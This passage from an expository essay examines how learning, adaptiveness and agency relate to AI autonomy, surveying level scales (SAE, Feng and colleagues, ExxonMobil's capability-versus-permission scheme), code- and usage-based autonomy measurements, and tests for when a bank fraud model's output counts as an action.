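Learning and autonomy also have separate definitions in engineering. *What is an intelligent system?* uses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of learning, under which a system learns from experience *E* if its performance at a class of tasks, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*. The definition does not mention who intervenes or who chooses the steps. Learning is off-line if the system has all its examples at the start, and on-line if it collects them as it works.

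On-line learning is what the EU's AI Act calls adaptiveness, which the Act allows but does not require. In its guidelines, the European Commission describes adaptiveness as closely related to autonomy (independence from human involvement) but distinct from it. An adaptive system's behaviour can change during use, so it may give a different result for the same input.

Autonomy and adaptiveness can occur separately. A fraud model that has stopped learning but freezes accounts overnight does not adapt, yet it makes its decisions without human involvement. A spam filter that updates itself whenever its owner corrects it, but only suggests which messages to delete, is adaptive and leaves every deletion to a person.

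Language models complicate the idea of "the same input". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes training, which changes a model's parameters, from in-context learning, in which a model responds differently because of instructions, examples or observations in its current input. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes this kind of adaptation out. At step *t*, the agent observes a state *sₜ* and has a record *Cₜ* of its earlier states, actions and rewards. It chooses an action *aₜ* with probability

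*π_θ*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *Cₜ*)

and then adds the latest state, action and reward to the record. The parameters *θ* never change. All the adaptation comes from the growing record.

Whether such an agent is adaptive depends on what counts as its input. If the input is only the current state, the agent is adaptive, because the same state can lead to a different action after a week of bad results. It is not adaptive if the input also includes the record, because the function is then the same as it was on the first day. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether any policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one has decided to count. The choice matters in practice, because a bank that checks only that an agent's weights are unchanged since March will miss whatever the agent has picked up from its record since then.

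### A test based on what would have happened

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a criterion for agency that doesn't mention learning. They define an agent as any system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. They want to capture the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move agents. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

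The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but ice makes it slip the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

- If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.
- If it heads left, the probability is 0.30.
- If someone now puts the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time, the two probabilities swap.

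A mouse that has learned of the change, for instance through repeated trials, will start heading left. To confirm that it adapts because of the consequences, an experimenter can cut the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. Moving the cheese should then not affect its choice.

The same test works on heating. A hand-set thermostat switches a heater on below 20 degrees. A second controller has learned the same policy by trial and error, because it was rewarded whenever the room moved closer to 20 degrees. Someone then replaces the heater with a cooling unit.

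| System | After the swap | Agent by this test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-set thermostat | Switches on when the room is cold and makes it colder | No |
| Thermostat together with its designers | Designers who knew of the swap would have reversed the rule | Yes |
| Trained controller, parameters frozen | Does the same as the thermostat | No |
| Controller together with its training process | Training with the cooling unit would have produced the opposite policy | Yes |
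| Controller that keeps learning | Reverses its policy after enough bad results | Yes |
| Frozen controller with a record of recent results | May stop switching on, although no parameter has changed | Depends on whether the record is part of the policy |

The first four verdicts follow what Kenton and colleagues say about thermostats and trained policies in general, and the last two apply their definition to harder cases. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes real machines of the adaptive kind, robotic grippers that adjust their policy when part of the gripper becomes less responsive to commands.

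Training does not change the verdict on the frozen controller, which fails just as the thermostat does. Each passes only in combination with whatever created it, but the creators are very different. Engineers would have had to notice the cooling unit and think about it to reverse the thermostat's rule, while the training process would have produced the reversed policy without anyone noticing anything. In this case, learning lets an automatic process do a job that otherwise requires a person who understands the heating.

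Later work has criticised the criterion in several ways, starting with *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*. The test requires a modeller to separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, such as the chance of slipping. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing defines a mechanism variable. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model that includes such variables but not in an equivalent model that leaves them out. They also object that the test gives only a yes or a no and is hard to apply in practice.

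They replace it with a score that measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For a mouse that heads towards visible cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best such prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing at random between two directions averages −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

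A graded measure makes sense, but this one loses the most useful part of the older test. The thermostat and the trained controller behave identically, so they get the same high score. After the swap, both reliably make a cold room colder, and the score stays just as high because MacDermott and colleagues count a policy that always does the worst thing as being as goal-directed as one that always does the best. They mention that such policies could be given a negative score instead, and acknowledge that a score measured in one set of conditions may not hold in others. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such score can be objective, since someone first has to decide whether the mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger.

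Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Abel and colleagues extend the point to every condition for agency, including where the system ends and its surroundings begin. The heating example supports their view, because the verdict changed once the training process counted as part of the system. The test is still useful, but anyone who calls a trained system an agent should specify whether they mean the trained policy alone or the policy together with the process that can retrain it.

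### Dretske on learning and reasons

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave learning a much larger role, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and again in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999). He wanted to know when a system acts as it does *because of* what one of its internal states indicates. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some internal states indicate outside conditions. The bend of the metal strip in an old thermostat indicates the temperature of the room.
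2. The strip switches on the heating because of its shape and the wiring. An engineer wired it that way because its shape indicates temperature, so what the strip indicates explains what the engineer did.
3. Learning can do this without an engineer. A bird eats a striped caterpillar and is sick. From then on, the internal state that indicates stripes makes the bird turn away, and it acquired this role because it indicates stripes.
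4. So in an animal that learns, what a state indicates helps to explain why it causes the behaviour, and the animal has its own reason for what it does.

Dretske did not think natural selection could replace learning here, because selection worked on a plant's ancestors and not on the plant itself.

This argument distinguishes the trained heating controller from the thermostat, which the previous test did not. During training, the state that indicates a cold room came to trigger the heater because acting on it earned rewards. Freezing the parameters afterward does not change that history. There are therefore grounds for saying that the trained controller acts for a reason, which do not apply to the thermostat, but they are weak because an engineer decided what would earn a reward.

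The main objection is that the learning happened in the past, whereas the controller's current parameters cause it to switch the heater on today. A new controller given the same parameters by an engineer would behave identically without having learned anything, so what the state indicates seems to play no part at the moment of action. Dretske responded by distinguishing what triggers a movement now from why the state is connected to that movement at all. He argued that what the state indicates explains the connection.

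This is a good answer to a question about explanation, but it is less helpful for deciding what a machine is allowed to do, because the trained controller and the typed-in copy will make the same mistakes.

### Learned refusals and added ones

Systems that can decline to answer show why a whole system is often the wrong unit for judging autonomy. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) discusses classifiers that can output "I do not know" instead of one of their normal answers. One of her examples is a program that classifies tumours as malignant or benign from two measurements, the perimeter of the smallest cell nucleus and the proportion of concave points. It might abstain because a case is ambiguous, or because the tumour is unlike any in the training data.

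Schuster distinguishes two ways to build in abstention, which she calls *attached* and *merged*. In an attached design, training produces an ordinary classifier, and a separate component decides when to withhold the classifier's answer. That component can be one line of code, such as "if the probability of the best answer is below 0.8, abstain". In a merged design, the classifier itself learns when to abstain.

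A simple merged design puts a price on each outcome during training. A correct answer costs 0, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.2. If the best answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average, so abstaining is cheaper whenever

1 − *p* > 0.2, that is, whenever *p* < 0.8.

With ideal training, a classifier in the merged design would abstain in exactly the same cases as one with the attached line of code. But a programmer wrote the attached rule, whereas in the merged design a programmer set a penalty for abstaining and training produced the rule. Schuster argues that the two designs differ in how autonomously they abstain. The tumour program with the attached rule learned to diagnose, but a programmer wrote its rule for abstaining, so its autonomy has to be judged separately for diagnosing and for abstaining.

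Refusing a request is often not a sign of independence, even though it can look like one. *What is an intelligent system?* gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a passenger's request to ignore traffic laws. The car refuses because its developer permanently included the goal of obeying them. Similarly, when an AI assistant declines to help with a scam, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a separate filter that blocks the request before it reaches the model. The user sees the same apology either way. The company can turn off the filter in a minute, but to change the trained refusal it would have to retrain the model or give it new instructions, then test whether anything else had changed.

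### What learning changes for an overseer

An investigator at the bank can read the written rule against internet payments on unsecured websites and object that it will block too many honest customers. But Schuster notes that neither users nor programmers can usually understand learned rules, because they are spread over the enormous number of parameters in a neural network. An overseer who can't read the rule has to test the system instead, and tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

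Researchers can recover some of what an agent has learned. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a varied enough set of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that others can extract this model from the agent's policy. An overseer could in principle use it to find out what the agent expects to happen. That would be valuable, but unlike a rule, the extracted model would not specify what the agent will do.

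Unfamiliar inputs are another difficulty. A written rule does nothing when none of its conditions apply. A trained classifier without an option to abstain always produces an answer, even for a tumour unlike any in its training data, and may give that answer a high score. This difference also affects who could have foreseen a mistake and who is to blame for it.

Finally, the overseer may have to work out what the system is aiming at, and watching it is not enough. Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe even a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting as pursuing that setting, and that any behaviour is consistent with a system that has no preferences.

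Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably a language model sticks to a stated goal in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, move through text mazes one step at a time, with the whole maze visible. Rotating a maze, mirroring it or swapping its start and finish did not significantly change the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

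The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas a model unaffected by keys would have taken that route about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of those runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key.

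These effects are modest. Fewer than 3 per cent of the moves in the maze without a door were non-optimal, and a gap of four percentage points over about 100 runs could easily be chance. But nobody told or programmed the model to collect keys. One plausible source is the training text, in which keys usually open something, though the experiment did not trace the cause. An overseer who tested only mazes with locked doors would have seen a perfect record and had no reason to suspect an attraction to keys.

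A system that learns can change after it has been tested. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares frozen agents with agents that adapt during a series of tasks, through either their context or their weights. In ScienceWorld, a simulated environment, agents can look around to list nearby objects and exits. Agents that adapted through their context did this much less often over the series, while those that adapted through their weights stayed closer to the frozen agents. In one example task, the context-adapting agent submitted its answer immediately in every attempt, whereas the frozen agent always ran a query first. Skipping a check saves time as long as the next task resembles the last one. An overseer who approved the agent partly because it checked before answering would need to test it again after it had been working for a while.

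## Degrees of autonomy, and how they differ from capability and permission

Whoever puts a tested system to work still has to decide how much of the task a person should keep. Engineers have been grading the options since the 1970s. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace the practice to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 proposed ten levels of automation for machines that people operated remotely under the sea:

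1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
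10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Of the bank's possible designs, a freeze that waits for the clerk's approval is at level 5 on this scale, and one that goes ahead unless the clerk objects within ten minutes is at level 6.

The scale's levels measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how far the computer narrows the options, and levels 7 to 9 concern what it tells the person afterwards. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each stage its own level of automation. When the fraud score appears on a clerk's screen, the bank has automated the first two stages almost completely and left the decision to the clerk. Acting is also largely automated, since software carries out the freeze once the clerk clicks.

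### Driving automation

The best-known scale today is for road vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) has six levels, based on who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong.

- Level 0: the driver does all the driving.
- Level 1: the system controls either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the system controls both, while the driver keeps watching the road.
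- Level 3: the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as heavy motorway traffic, but the driver must take over on request.
- Level 4: within its conditions, such as one city centre, the system also copes with its own failures.
- Level 5: the system does all of this without such limits.

A level of driving automation applies to the feature that is switched on, not to the car. It describes the roles that the design gives the driver and the system, even if they don't perform them. A driver who ignores the road while using level 1 cruise control still has the role of driver. The scale excludes emergency braking because the intervention is brief, so a car operating at level 0 may still brake automatically.

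SAE International advises against the word "autonomous" in the April 2021 edition of its driving automation taxonomy, which is still current. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a technically equivalent text, lists the word as a deprecated term, along with "self-driving". According to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021), the reason is that everyday speech, state laws and the industry all use the word differently. SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), reported that engineers also worry the word suggests a machine that governs itself.

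### Five roles for the user

Driving is one task with familiar parts, whereas an AI agent may do many unrelated tasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, therefore names its five levels after the role the user has while the agent works. Its example is a single agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. At each level, the agent gets the same request, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

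| Level | User's role | What happens to the request | Control the user has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports or completes code. | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user keeps the data analysis and hands over the reading, and both work in parallel. | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. |
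| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work. It asks which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable. | The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses datasets and a report format. It asks only for logins, missing keys and sign-off. | The user approves or rejects, and can decide beforehand which actions need approval. |
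| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures. | The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. |

At level 3, the "consultant" is the user, who advises the agent. Levels 3 and 4 differ in the kind of question the agent asks. At level 3 it might ask what the user wants from the report, while at level 4 it picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

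The agent's model, tools and surroundings are the same in every row. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability (how well an agent performs a task) and from agency (in their use, what its tools let it do). One of their example agents can call only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of sums without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. Another has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

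The argument shows that a developer can give an agent less autonomy than it could manage. It is less convincing about giving an agent more. A developer can remove every approval step from a weak agent, but on a hard task that agent fails without anyone noticing. So capability limits which levels of autonomy are worth using, even if it doesn't limit which ones a developer can build.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, grade agency from 1 (only reasoning about text the agent receives) through 3 (read-only access to outside sources) to 5 (changes that are hard to undo, such as payments). They argue that autonomy and agency are coupled in practice, because people have fewer chances to correct an agent that works alone. An agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal page can safely run by itself, since it can't alter any official record. An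 agent that updates official records can still be useful if a person triggers each step.

This is a claim about which combinations of autonomy and agency are sensible. It is hard to state without treating the two as separate, so it doesn't refute Feng and colleagues.

### What a system can do and what it may do

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's levels to AI agents. At A.0, a system does only what its principal, usually a person, dictates. At A.1, it can do a single automated task, and at A.2, a range of them while the principal stays ready to take control. At A.3, it can do most tasks but needs input on critical choices. At A.4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it can do everything without oversight. The paper rates three other properties separately: how much a system can affect its surroundings,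 how complex its goals are, and how many kinds of task it can handle.

Their wording mixes what a system can do with what people let it do. "Can do most tasks" describes an ability, while "the principal stays ready" describes an arrangement. If a company adds an approval step to an A.3 agent, the agent is as able as before but its principal is more involved, so it is unclear whether the agent's level has dropped.

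In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) avoid this by rating the two separately. They start from the fact that an office employee may be able to do something and still need approval for it.

| Level | Capability | Allowed autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Returns a result when called | "Hands on": a person runs each task and calls the agent for it |
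| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | "Instructions on": the agent recommends and people carry out everything |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that people define | "Eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, with approval, a way back or some other safeguard |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve the steps |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation and adapts | "Mind off": people set policies and the agent decides within them |

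Reviewers first assess capability, which puts a ceiling on permission. They then look for the highest allowed level at which the organisation accepts the risk. Writing *c* for capability and *a* for allowed autonomy, the rule is roughly

*a* = the highest level ≤ *c* with acceptable risk

If even level 1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

ExxonMobil has applied this to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its component agents are each at capability level 3, but together they can take the instruction "find and fix data gaps" and complete the repair, so the whole system is at level 4. ExxonMobil lets it operate only at level 3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability level 3 but may only advise, because no one can undo a wrong choice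 of equipment once the equipment is down a well. These are the company's accounts of its own decisions, and they don't compare the results with how the systems would have done if allowed a higher level.

The ceiling is too low for the calculator agent. A system that only returns sums would presumably have capability level 1, which would limit it to "hands on", yet it can run unattended all day without much risk. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a narrow scope, but their table of ceilings does not allow this.

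### One coding agent on three scales

Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, is a useful test because users can change how often it asks for approval. By default it must ask before each action, but users can turn this off. The table compares the default with two arrangements in which the agent acts without asking. In the first, it works on a separate copy of the code, where every change can be undone and someone monitors the agent. In the second, it works on the live service that customers use.

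| Arrangement | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | Capability (Zheng and colleagues) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks before each action | 1 or 2 | A.2 or A.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Doesn't ask, separate copy | 4 | A.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Doesn't ask, live service | 4 | A.3 | 4 | 4 |

Zheng and colleagues place advanced coding agents at capability level 4. The other ratings come from applying each scale's wording, and some are debatable. In the default arrangement, for example, the constant approvals suggest an operator, but the agent does much of the planning and the user can edit its work, which suggests a collaborator.

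Switching off approvals moves the agent two or three levels on the user-role scale but does not change its capability level. Connecting it to the live service does not change the user's role, but it raises the level of permission the agent needs because some of its mistakes are now irreversible. Either change hardly moves the agent on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale. If "can" in that scale refers to ability, an agent that asks before each action is already at A.3.

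They would presumably record the live connection under efficacy, their term for an agent's effect on its surroundings. They grade impact from 1 to 3 and the environment as simulated (1), mediated by people (2) or physical (3). For any agent that can change something, their matrix amounts to

efficacy = impact + environment − 1

A constrained robot in a physical space therefore gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. But none of the three environments fits a coding agent that deletes customers' records, because it is not in a simulation, needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object.

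### What a single number hides

Objections to level scales are older than AI agents. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that they focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator. It also pointed out that a single system's functions can be under different degrees of human control at the same time. A drone may hold its own course while a person aims the camera.

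*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), by Jeffrey Bradshaw and three co-authors, lists as its first myth the idea that autonomy has one dimension. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other, and a single level of autonomy would not show which one it has.

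Sifakis's five functions (perception, reflection, goal management, planning and self-adaptation) make the objection precise. If either a person or a machine performs each function, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. One system is clearly more autonomous than another with the same goals if its machine performs every function the other's does and at least one more. But a system that automates only perception and planning cannot be ranked against one that automates only goal management. Sifakis calls this a partial order, and a single ladder can represent it only by ranking systems that have no natural ranking.

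Defenders of levels have two good replies. First, Parasuraman and his colleagues had already given each stage its own level by 2000, so the objection applies to careless use of the scales. Second, levels predict how automation affects the people using it. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people worse at coping when the automation failed. The damage was greatest once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Mica Endsley (2018) also defended levels, arguing that designers still have to choose how much to automate and need a way to describe that choice.

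These replies justify levels for separate functions, but not one number for a whole AI agent. SAE's scale can use one number because it rates a single feature of a single task, and the parts of driving pass to the system in a fixed order as the levels rise. There is no such order for an agent that both writes code and answers customers. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* adds another axis for how many agents are running at once. Watching one agent closely is different from letting a program assign a queue of work to many agents and stepping in only when something fails.

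Combining several ratings into one can bring the problem back. Liu and colleagues score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions of risk, including autonomy and reversibility. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages about 1.17, which looks safe. They therefore class an agent as high risk if it has at least one 3 or is at Feng's level 5. This is cautious, but it puts the calculator agent, which runs without supervision, in the same class as an agent authorized to make payments.

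### Measuring autonomy from code

If autonomy is a design decision, some of it should be visible in the program. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tested this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers read the code without running it and graded each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes:

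- which actions the agents can take;
- how far the environment confines them;
- whether the order of their interactions is fixed;
- how often they consult a person;
- how well someone can monitor them.

Many grades depend on a single setting. AutoGen's human-input setting, for example, can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Eight of the ten applications got the highest grade for actions because they could run arbitrary code. Seven got the highest grade for human input, meaning the agents never consult the user.

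The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. Overall agreement was a respectable 0.64, but it was only 0.47 on monitoring and 0.30 on actions, partly because developers can add tools that AutoGen's own settings don't reveal. The method was therefore least reliable on what an agent can do, which is what an overseer would want to know first.

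The grades for human input also have problems. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that needs a person while the others run alone, yet Dream Team got the highest grade for autonomy on this attribute and GraphRAG the lowest. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click, and they think the answer may depend on what the approval is for. Inspecting the code can reveal that a program pauses for a person, but not whether that person reads anything before approving.

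Inspection still takes few resources, and it carries no risk of harm from a running agent. It also showed that most developers had kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, which suggests that whoever writes the defaults strongly influences how autonomous other people's agents are.

Feng and colleagues propose running the agent with a helper available. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its score reaches some threshold *T*, it is at level 5. If not, the helper gives approvals, then advice, then hands-on assistance, until the agent reaches *T*. The least help that suffices determines the level. This test would capture interactions that code inspection misses, but it weakens their own distinction between autonomy and capability. An incompetent agent designed to run without a user would fail alone and get a low level. Raising *T* would also lower an agent's level without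 any change in its design.

### Measuring autonomy from use

Usage records show how much independence people actually give an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code's turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

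The rise was steady across releases of new models, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. That seems right, but turn length is a crude measure, because a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn without being less independent. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so turn length depends partly on who uses the product.

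Approvals and interruptions are more direct evidence. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Alternatively, people who were comfortable with the agent from the start may be the ones who stay for 750 sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but its absence could mean either that the work was fine or that nobody was looking.

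Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls, single uses of a tool such as running a command, by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls, and 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. The share with a person involved was 87 per cent on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so the true overall share could be lower than 73 per cent. It could also be higher, because a customer's staff may review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

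Capability tests give much larger numbers than usage records. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic sees a gap between what models can handle and what people let them do. Such a gap is plausible, but these figures can't measure its size, because METR's five hours is how long a person would need and Anthropic's 45 minutes is how long the agent ran.

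Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to what the critics of levels wanted, because it separates planning from execution. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning.

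These shares give every decision equal weight. Choosing a programming language counts as much as choosing to overwrite a database, so a user could make most of the decisions but not the most important one. The study also covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that a substantial share of activity is non-interactive, meaning that no one exchanges messages with the agent as it works.

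## When an output becomes an action

To count how many of an agent's actions a person approved, one must be able to tell when the agent has acted. At the bank, most people would say that freezing an account is an action and that producing a fraud score nobody reads is not. Three tests apply to the cases in between.

An output is an action under the execution test when a machine carries it out without further approval from a person. The European Commission uses this test to determine when a recommendation becomes a decision.

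An output is an action under the reliance test when people nearly always follow it. A score on a clerk's screen would qualify if clerks froze 99 of every 100 accounts it flagged, even though a clerk has to click to freeze each one. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment.

Under the effect test, an output is an action if producing or publishing it changes the world in a way that depends on what the output is. This excludes changes that any output would have caused, such as warming the processor. Suppose a clerk sees a score of 0.97, keeps the customer on the phone for twenty minutes and then leaves the account alone. The clerk did not freeze the account, but the customer still lost twenty minutes because of the score. Poole and Mackworth's chapter on artint.info is close to this test, since it treats agents with the same effect in the world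 as equally good.

The tests differ on the stage at which an output becomes an action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. At the bank, these might be a 0.97 chance of fraud, the word "freeze" on a screen, the clerk's choice and the change in the account system. Only execution counts as an action under the execution test, but a recommendation can count under the reliance test, and a prediction alone can count under the effect test.

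### Where the agent ends

Reinforcement learning defines action precisely, but the definition depends on where one draws the line between agent and environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, divides the world into these two parts. At each step *t*, the agent receives a description of the environment's state *Sₜ* and selects an action *Aₜ*. The environment then returns a reward *Rₜ*₊₁ and a new state *Sₜ*₊₁. An action is therefore whatever the agent passes to the environment.

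Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. Even a robot's motors and joints usually count as environment, because the agent can choose a motor's voltage but not how the motor responds. The boundary depends on what the agent can control rather than what it knows, so a motor can be part of the environment even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

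The boundary between agent and environment can move with the task. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, an agent runs a vat of bacteria by choosing target temperatures, and a lower-level controller switches the heaters. In another, an agent sets the motor voltages of a robot arm directly, because smooth movement requires it. The book also includes an exercise on what counts as a driver's actions, which could be pressing the pedals, turning the tyres against the road, twitching muscles, or choosing where to go. All four can describe the same journey, so in practice the boundary depends on which decision one wants to study.

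At the bank, one could draw the boundary in at least four places.

| Inside the boundary | The action | Left in the environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fraud model | A score of 0.97 | The threshold program, the account system and the customer |
| The model and the threshold program | The command to freeze | The account system and the customer |
| Both of these and the account system | Refusing the card | The shop and the customer |
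| The whole bank, including its clerks | How the bank treats the customer | The customer |

Moving the boundary does not change what happens at the till. The boundary can also be moved within a learning system. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) discusses how a step that processes data before the learning algorithm receives it can be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. The choice can lead to different mathematical guarantees for the same problem. Abel and colleagues add that one could draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers.

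The choice changes who seems to have acted. A company that sells the fraud model can accurately say that its product only produces scores, while the customer can accurately say that the bank's computer refused her card. The reinforcement learning definition can't settle their disagreement, because it makes every output an action of something. The three tests can't settle it either until someone specifies which system they apply to. The execution test, for example, gives different answers for the model alone and for the model connected to an account system.

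### One prediction, two actions

Suppose the model gives a payment a 0.10 chance of being fraudulent. The bank estimates that a missed fraud costs 500 dollars and a wrongful freeze costs 40. Assume that a justified freeze prevents the whole loss and that leaving an honest payment alone costs nothing. The average costs are then:

- freezing: 0.90 × 40 = 36 dollars;
- leaving the account alone: 0.10 × 500 = 50 dollars.

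Freezing is cheaper, so the program freezes the account. In general, write *p* for the chance of fraud, *F* for the cost of a wrongful freeze and *M* for the cost of a missed fraud. Freezing is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, that is, when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

With the bank's figures, the threshold is 40/(40 + 500), or about 0.074. Suppose the managers decide that a wrongful freeze costs 100 dollars, because some customers leave. Freezing then costs 90 dollars on average, and the threshold rises to 100/600, or about 0.167. The model's prediction is still 0.10, which is now below the threshold, so the program leaves the account alone because the managers changed a cost.

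Among 1,000 payments that each have a 0.10 chance of fraud, the lower threshold freezes 900 honest customers' accounts to stop 100 frauds. If the 40 dollars covers only the bank's own expenses, the rule leaves out what those customers lose.

A threshold also implies how much worse one kind of error is than the other, even if nobody calculated this. The bank may have chosen 0.9 in its earlier rule simply because it seemed high enough, but freezing at that score makes sense only if a wrongful freeze is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, or if the score isn't a true probability.

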